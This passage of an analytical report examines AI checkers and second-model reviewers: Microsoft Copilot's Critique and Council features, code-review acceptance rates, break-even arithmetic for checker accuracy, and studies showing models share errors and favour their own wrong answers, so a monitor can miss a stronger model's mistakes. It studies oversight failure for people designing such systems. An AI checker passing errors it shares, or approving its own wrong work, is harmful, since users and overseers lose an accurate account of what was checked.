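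Several participants in the U-Lens study treated unmarked text as if it needed no checking. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. But at least one, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marks. Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, so people may also overlook errors in such details when nothing is marked. A comparison group reading plain text could have shown how much of the skipping the marks caused.

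Text can be unmarked because its score passed the threshold or because the system never scored it. Unscored text would be common in reasoning traces. ReasonDiag, for example, skipped about two-fifths of the sentences in its test because they made no checkable claim. Mei and colleagues recommend that interfaces make clear what they have and haven't checked. They could do this by showing unscored steps in grey.

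Small chances of error also add up across steps. In the earlier example, forty steps each scored 0.98, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave all of them unmarked. An interface could show the estimated chance that the trace contains an error, so that readers don't assume a trace with no red has no mistakes.

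## Microsoft Copilot and other products with a second model

Some products have a second model revise a text before anyone reads it, instead of using colours or labels to show readers which parts a checker doubted. The main example is Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a long report. Its Critique feature has one model draft the report and another revise it. The second model reviews the whole report, not the steps of a reasoning trace.

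### What Critique does and what users see

Microsoft announced Critique, which uses two models, on 30 March 2026 in gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on its Copilot blog. The first model plans the research, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. The second model checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. It then writes an improved version.

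The post says only that the models come from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's help page on Critique says that GPT writes the report and Claude makes the second pass. According to a statement in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*, Microsoft expects the process to work in both directions in future, so these roles may change.

gauravanand describes the review as strengthening the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". But the reviewer writes the version that the user receives, and the post credits Critique with filling gaps in coverage. Some of the content therefore probably comes from the reviewer, and the post doesn't mention a further pass to check it.

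The announcement and the help page describe only the finished report and don't mention a way to see the first draft, the reviewer's objections or a list of changes. Users can watch some of the research as it happens. Ho writes in *6 surprising ways a new AI agent can help you crush it*, a Microsoft feature article, that they can see Researcher's "chain of thought" to help them verify its responses. The article doesn't mention Critique, so it is unclear whether the reviewer's reasoning appears there too. Even if it does, users would have to pick the objections out of a long account of the research, and they would have no draft to compare with the final text.

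Microsoft's pages are also inconsistent about whether Critique runs by default. *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* says it does when an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models. *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators, originally tied Critique to the "Auto" setting, but since April it has said that Critique runs when users select it by name. If the default still applies anywhere, some users may not know that a second model has revised their report.

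Critique is available only through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Critique's entry in Microsoft's product roadmap, *RM558538* (2026), originally listed a general release date of July 2026, but in August Microsoft changed the date to December.

According to the help page, Critique makes reports "more reliable and easier to trust". A report can become easier to trust without becoming more reliable. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw what they believed was a second AI's check trusted the first AI more but caught far fewer of its errors.

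### Microsoft's benchmark result

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields such as medicine and law. Researchers at universities and the AI search company Perplexity based the tasks on real users' requests. A language model grades each report for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations, using criteria written for that task.

Microsoft reported that, in its own test, Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's Deep Research, the best system in the original DRACO paper. Microsoft also gives this as a relative gain of 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. It ran only its own system and took the other scores from the paper, but it used the same grading procedure, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. The Decoder notes that the comparison omits OpenAI's newer Deep Research, which is based on GPT-5.

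The two products differ in many ways besides the reviewer, so the seven-point lead doesn't measure the effect of adding one. A comparison with Researcher using a single model would measure that effect better.

| Part of the grade | Gain from Critique (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Breadth and depth | 3.33 |
| Presentation | 3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 |

Citation quality also improved, but by less than breadth and depth. If the overall score is an average of the four parts on the same scale, Critique added at most 3.33 points to it. More than half of Researcher's seven-point lead over Perplexity's system would then have come from something else, and Researcher would have been ahead even without Critique.

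All four gains were statistically significant, as were the overall gains in eight of the ten fields. But gauravanand reports no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so some or all of the gain could come from adding a second pass rather than from using a different model. According to the post, citations improved mainly because Critique made better use of the existing sources, not because it found more. If the first model missed an important document, the reviewer may not detect the omission.

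A better report is useful to someone who plans to rely on it, but no users took part in the benchmark, so it isn't evidence that people detect more errors. Suppose a draft has ten errors and a reader catches 60% of them, leaving four. If a second model reduces the ten errors to six and the reader is just as careful, about two remain. But if the reader is less careful because another model has reviewed the report, and catches only 30%, the reader still misses about four, as many as without the second model.

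### Council's side-by-side reports

In Researcher's other new feature, Council, GPT and Claude each research the same question and write a full report. According to Microsoft's help page, users receive both, with a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds.

Suppose one report gives a supplier's price increase as 4% and the other gives it as 6%. The user can compare the sources and perhaps find that the lower figure applies only to existing customers. With Critique, the user might have seen only one of the figures.

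A disagreement between the models gives some reason to look more closely, because Council doesn't require either model to oppose the other, unlike a display that presents arguments for and against every answer. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because different models can make the same mistake.

Users have much more to read, and many will probably start with the summary, which a separate judge model writes. A user who reads nothing else depends on that model to notice the differences that matter. gauravanand says the summary covers differences in size, framing and interpretation, but gives no figures for how many it misses. In Google DeepMind's experiment, two complete fact-checks of a single sentence didn't help people, and two research reports are much longer.

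The automatic setting in Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, divides a complex request among several models and combines their work into one result, according to Microsoft (2026). Each model does a different part, so the user can't compare two answers to the same question even though the product uses several models.

### Code review and accepted comments

AI code reviewers usually leave comments beside the changed lines, and the developer decides what to do about them. This makes it easy to count how often developers act on a comment, but that acceptance rate is not the same as the share of comments that are right.

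If p is the share of comments that are right, a the share of right comments that developers act on, and f the share of wrong comments that they act on, then

acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × f

The three invented tools below all have an acceptance rate of 60%.

| | Comments that are right | Right comments acted on | Wrong comments acted on | Accepted comments that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
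| Tool A | 90% | 65% | 15% | 97.5% |
| Tool B | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool C | 40% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

A company that knew only the acceptance rate couldn't tell these tools apart. With Tool C, half of the changes would be made to fix problems that don't exist. Many of those changes might be harmless, such as an unnecessary check for a missing value, but others could introduce bugs.

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews didn't help developers find more of the planted problems, although the 89% rate would look excellent in a product report. Developers may not recognise a wrong comment, just as participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues often accepted incorrect assertions.

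Developers may also act on a comment they don't believe. A small change can be quicker than arguing, and some teams require developers to resolve every comment before merging the code. A coding agent may also apply the suggestion without a person judging it. Conversely, a developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or the fix belongs in a separate change.

The acceptance rate also doesn't count the errors a tool misses. A tool that commented only on misspelled names might have almost all its comments accepted while missing every serious bug. OpenAI chose precision over recall for its code reviewer, which may be sensible, but that choice should raise the acceptance rate even if the tool catches fewer bugs.

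A company could check whether the comments are right by giving a random sample, including rejected comments, to engineers who don't know what the developer decided. Where possible, the engineers could write a test that fails because of the reported bug and passes after the fix. To measure the tool's overall value, the company could switch it off for a random half of code changes and compare how many bugs later appear in each half.

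### Silent correction and visible comments

Critique and a code reviewer can find the same mistake but leave the user with different things to do.

| What the second model does | Silent correction | Visible comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects to an error | The error disappears | The user can fix the error but may dismiss the comment |
| Objects to a correct statement | A new error may appear in ordinary text | The user can reject the comment but may believe it |
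| Misses an error | The error remains in a reviewed report | The error remains with no comment beside it |

Silent correction works best when the second model is usually right and the user couldn't judge its objections. It also saves people from reading about mistakes that no longer matter, such as a citation to the wrong page. But when the second model replaces a correct statement with a wrong one, the user sees neither the original statement nor any sign that it was disputed. This does the most harm when the user knows more than either model. An employee who negotiated the supplier's 4% increase would immediately reject a comment that it should be 6%, but might not notice the wrong figure in a finished report.

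Comments improve on silent correction only if people reject enough of the bad ones without dismissing too many of the good ones. If a draft has four errors, and the second model would correct three of them but make one correct statement wrong, silent correction leaves two errors. In Google DeepMind's experiment, people who saw the full fact-check agreed with 86% of its correct verdicts and 55% of its wrong ones. If people accepted comments at those rates, an average of 1.97 errors would remain, which is almost no improvement for the extra reading. If they accepted 95% of the good comments and 10% of the bad ones, the average would be 1.25. The DeepMind rates come from single sentences on which the checker was unsure, so the 1.97 estimate is only a rough guide.

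Showing the old and new versions of a report together might help readers judge a correction. A similar display helped some students using LeanSide find their own mistakes, although report readers would be comparing two versions of a model's text instead of a model's version with their own.

A product could also hide corrections to spelling and layout but show changes to figures, conclusions and sources. It would need to show deleted claims too, because readers can't question the removal of a sentence they never saw. The second model would have to decide which changes were important enough to show, and could misjudge that as well.

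Microsoft is already more open in Analyst, its Copilot agent for data analysis. Microsoft says users can view the Python code as it runs and check the work. This is most useful to people who can read code, but anyone who asked for a report could understand a note that a figure had changed from 4% to 6%.

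## When the checker is wrong

Every checker is sometimes wrong, so showing its verdicts helps people with some answers and harms them with others. Whether the help outweighs the harm depends on how often the checker is right and how people respond to its right and wrong verdicts.

### The break-even point

Suppose the checker is right in a share q of cases. Seeing its output raises people's accuracy by G points where it is right and lowers it by L points where it is wrong. The net change is

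qG − (1 − q)L

and the display breaks even when

q = L / (G + L)

In Google DeepMind's comparison, showing people the full fact-check with verdicts raised their scores by about 15 points on sentences where the checker was right and lowered them by about 16 where it was wrong. With effects of that size, the checker has to be right more than 52% of the time (16/31) for the fact-check to help overall. It was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so people did slightly better overall.

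G and L also depend on the person. If someone is right 70% of the time without help, whether or not the checker is right, and then copies every verdict, they gain 30 percentage points where the checker is right and lose 70 where it is wrong. They break even when the checker is right 70% of the time, the same as their unaided accuracy. An expert who is right 90% of the time would need a checker that is right more than 90% of the time to gain from copying it. People who can recognise some wrong verdicts lose less, so they can benefit from a less accurate checker.

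### Errors among the answers that pass

The formula treats all wrong verdicts alike, but false flags and missed errors affect the user differently. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. The table compares two checkers that each flag 10% of the correct answers. One misses 30% of the errors, and the other misses 60% because it shares more of the model's blind spots.

| | Misses 30% of errors | Misses 60% of errors |
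| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 80 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers passed | 60 | 120 |
| Correct answers passed | 720 | 720 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Share of flags that are true | 64% | 50% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 86% | 80% |

Without a checker, 20% of the answers are wrong. A pass from the first checker cuts the chance of a wrong answer by more than half, and a pass from the second cuts it by less than a third. Users would have trouble noticing the difference. The second checker raises fewer flags, 160 instead of 220, so the same answers would look better.

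Its verdicts are right 80% of the time, which is no better than calling every answer correct. A company could also mistake the second checker for the first if it had tested the checker only on another model's errors.

### Mistakes that models share

When two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

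Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. But the cause matters little to a user, since a checker prone to the same wrong answer as the model will probably pass it.

Using models from different developers reduces the overlap, but by varying amounts. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors only 2 points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. On the larger one, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture another 8. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across developers.

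Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. They had nine models judge other models' answers without a reference solution. The judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

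Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on its test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. An interface that told users how many models agreed would sometimes show strong agreement on a wrong answer.

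### Checking another model's work

A checker can examine the proposed answer, so it might catch an error that it would have made itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often the answers a checker accepted were right than all answers were. In the 1,000-answer example, this gain is 12.3 points for the first checker and 5.7 for the second.

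The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a strong version of this bias in six small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

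Even when the models reworked the question without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they produced the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Turning the disagreement between two answers into one specific question about the image worked better. This check caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones.

The closest evidence on checks of individual steps comes from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics. Three models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the checker, it could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. A weak checker may therefore do well in tests on a weak model's traces but fail on the stronger model it is meant to check.

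A stronger checker can pass fewer of a model's errors even if a larger share of its own mistakes match the model's. Suppose a checker works out its own answer and passes the model's answer only if the two match. If it also gets half of the model's missed questions wrong, and gives the model's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it passes 30% of the model's errors. A stronger checker might get only 30% of the missed questions wrong and give the model's wrong answer in 80% of those cases, so it would pass 24% of the errors.

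*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how well reviewers found 150 errors planted in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). One fresh review by Opus 4.6 plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

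This is a single-author preprint. The experiment used planted errors instead of Claude's own mistakes, so it could underestimate the advantage of an outside reviewer on a model's natural errors. The mixed pair still left 43% of the errors for a person to find.

### Second opinions that disagree

All of these studies tested models without users. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested how people respond to a second verdict shown beside an AI's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, helped by an AI model that was right on 15. Some workers also saw another worker's verdict, without reasons. The researchers had collected these second opinions earlier, from workers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time, or rarely.

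In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance at every level of agreement with the AI. When the second opinions usually agreed with it, over-reliance fell by 12.0 points and under-reliance rose by 6.1.

In the break-even formula, q must here be the share of reviews the AI gets wrong, because those are the ones where the second opinion helps. The break-even point is then 6.1/18.1, or about 34%. The AI was wrong on only 25% of the reviews, which implies a net loss of about 1.6 points, though the measured difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The calculation also supports the researchers' warning that second opinions are more likely to lower accuracy when the first AI is better.

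People followed the AI less when the second opinion contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they did not follow it more when the second opinion agreed. The second opinions were not very reliable. The published agreement rates imply that the workers who usually agreed with the AI were right on about 72% of the reviews, and those who seldom agreed were right on about 42%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told some of the 516 participants that the second opinions came from another AI model. The opinions were really the same workers' judgments, so only the label differed. The label had no significant overall effect on reliance. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions, including one that was told they came from an AI.

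In the first experiment, the median participant finished in 176 seconds, although the reviews came to at least 5,600 words. Most participants can't have read them in full, and many probably relied mostly on the verdicts on the screen. The result may hold reasonably well for users in a hurry, but people who read the material could be better at judging which side of a disagreement is right.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Just over a third of those who had the button used it. Among the 31 who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly. The result is promising, but participants chose whether to click, and matching on traits such as age and education can't remove every other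 difference between those who clicked and those who had no button.

### True headlines that ChatGPT called false

In the film-review experiments, the verdicts that contradicted correct ones came without explanations. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, measured the effect of false flags that came with explanations. They showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people or none. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

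| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines (20) | False headlines (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT mislabelled was 12.8 points lower among participants who always saw its fact-checks than among those who saw none. Belief in the two false headlines that it labelled "unsure" was 9.1 points higher. Participants may have taken "unsure" to mean that the headline could well be true.

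Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved this by 18 points, but the researchers collected those responses a year later, and the human fact-checks also commented on the publisher's reputation. The analysis by verdict was exploratory, and its results for the two harmful cases rest on very few headlines.

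Correct verdicts made people more willing to share true headlines, by 11 points, but the paper reports no significant improvement in what people believed. If correct verdicts really had no benefit for belief (G = 0), the checker would have to be right 100% of the time to break even, so even rare mistakes would make the display harmful on average.

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but most of its flags could still be wrong in everyday use because most news that people see is true. If 100 of 1,000 headlines were false and the error rates stayed the same, ChatGPT would correctly flag 90 false headlines and wrongly flag 180 true ones, so only a third of its 270 flags would be right.

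Another group could choose whether to open the fact-checks. When ChatGPT had correctly labelled a headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The fact-check probably didn't cause this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have already made up their minds, opened it for confirmation, then disregarded an answer they didn't like.

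### Giving up on a checker after one mistake

People can also respond to a wrong verdict by rejecting the checker altogether. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) describes a browser extension for checking statistical claims in articles. Its automatic checker uses GPT-4.1 to write and run code on the article's dataset, then displays a verdict with its reasoning and a chart. Users can also question a chatbot, look through the data or build their own charts. The researchers observed 22 people, most of them experienced with AI and data visualisation, as they checked an article about films.

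One participant stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after an early wrong verdict and relied mainly on charts. This can be reasonable, because a single early mistake can be strong evidence that a checker is unreliable. Suppose a new user thinks a checker is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60%. A wrong first verdict is four times as likely from the worse checker, so the chance of having the better one falls from 50% to 20%, and the accuracy the user should expect falls from 75% to 66%. A user who can do better than 66% without the checker has reason to stop using it.

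Participants in this study may have lost little accuracy by departing from the checker's verdicts. On 79 verdicts about claims that the researchers had also labelled, the checker matched the researchers' labels 71% of the time, and the participants matched them 76% of the time. The participants' figure includes verdicts they reached with the checker's help, so it doesn't measure how well they would have done alone.

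Most of the checker's mistakes were the kind that users don't notice. It wrongly rejected a true claim in only 1 of 45 cases but failed to recognise a misleading one in 17 of 29. Participants failed to recognise the misleading claim in 14 of those 29 cases. Most of these failures concerned a claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling because dramas have the highest average rating. As with the ticks beside the discount calculation, the checker approved correct arithmetic but missed the mistake, which here was drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from the average.

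The study had no control group without the checker, so it can't show whether the checker's approval led people to accept the claim. A user who doesn't notice that the checker missed an error has no reason to trust it less.

### Correct flags with wrong reasons

A checker can also flag a real error but explain it wrongly. In the discount trace, a critic might flag the line that takes 15% off both items but say that the discount should have been 10%. A user who believed this would change the total from 204 euros to 216, which is still wrong. A user who knew the discount was 15% might dismiss the flag and keep 204. ProcessBench would count this flag as a success because it tests only whether the checker identifies the first wrong step.

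The FYI study offers some indirect evidence about such cases. Participants lost trust when tools gave inconsistent numbers, even if the numbers supported the same conclusion. One participant got different correlations from the automatic checker and the chatbot and asked why they didn't match. But Nguyen-Truong and colleagues did not measure whether a wrong reason made anyone reject a correct flag or make a bad correction.

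The most direct evidence of harm is for false flags, which reduced people's belief in true headlines. Reviewers using OpenAI's critic also included some nonexistent bugs in their reports. The clearest evidence on missed errors comes from the study by Irons and colleagues, in which people who saw an explanation caught far fewer wrong answers than people who could open the whole article. Most of those explanations were arguments for the wrong answer, which mislead people more than leaving it unmarked. The effect of an unmarked error is less certain because the U-Lens study had no group reading plain text. Google DeepMind's figures for wrong verdicts combine false flags and missed errors, so we can't tell from them which does more harm.

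None of these experiments gave people correct flags with deliberately wrong reasons. Researchers could test this by showing three groups the same wrong step, flagged with a correct reason, a wrong reason or no reason, and asking each person to correct it. Counting only how many people agreed that the step was wrong would miss the harm. These studies tested answers, claims and code, so the size of each effect on a reasoning trace is unknown. In a long trace, where false flags can easily outnumber true ones, a small effect from each flag could add up.

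### Simply following an accurate checker

The break-even calculation partly supports following a sufficiently accurate checker without weighing each verdict, since copying helps anyone who is right less often than the checker. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the checker alone was more accurate over the full set of sentences than people who used its help. Asking users to think for themselves can make results worse when they are poor at recognising the checker's mistakes.

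A checker's high accuracy can be misleading when the model it checks is usually right. Suppose only 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checker flags half of those and 5% of the correct ones. Its verdicts are right 93.2% of the time, but someone who accepted every answer would be right 96% of the time.

Following this checker would stop 20 wrong answers and reject 48 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which could easily be true for drug doses but probably isn't for film recommendations. Whether a checker is "sufficiently accurate" therefore depends on the errors it makes and the harm they do in a particular use.

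The checker's accuracy can also change even if the checker stays the same. A company might replace the first model with a stronger one whose errors are harder to catch, or users might start asking about subjects nobody has tested the checker on. Users who follow every verdict are unlikely to notice the decline. The company would need to keep testing the checker on a sample of answers that someone has judged independently.

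Where such tests show that following the checker works best, users have little reason to read and approve each verdict. The system could act on verdicts automatically, for example by discarding a flagged answer and trying again. A calculator can correct a wrong sum without user approval, but that wouldn't fix a misread question like the one behind the discount error.
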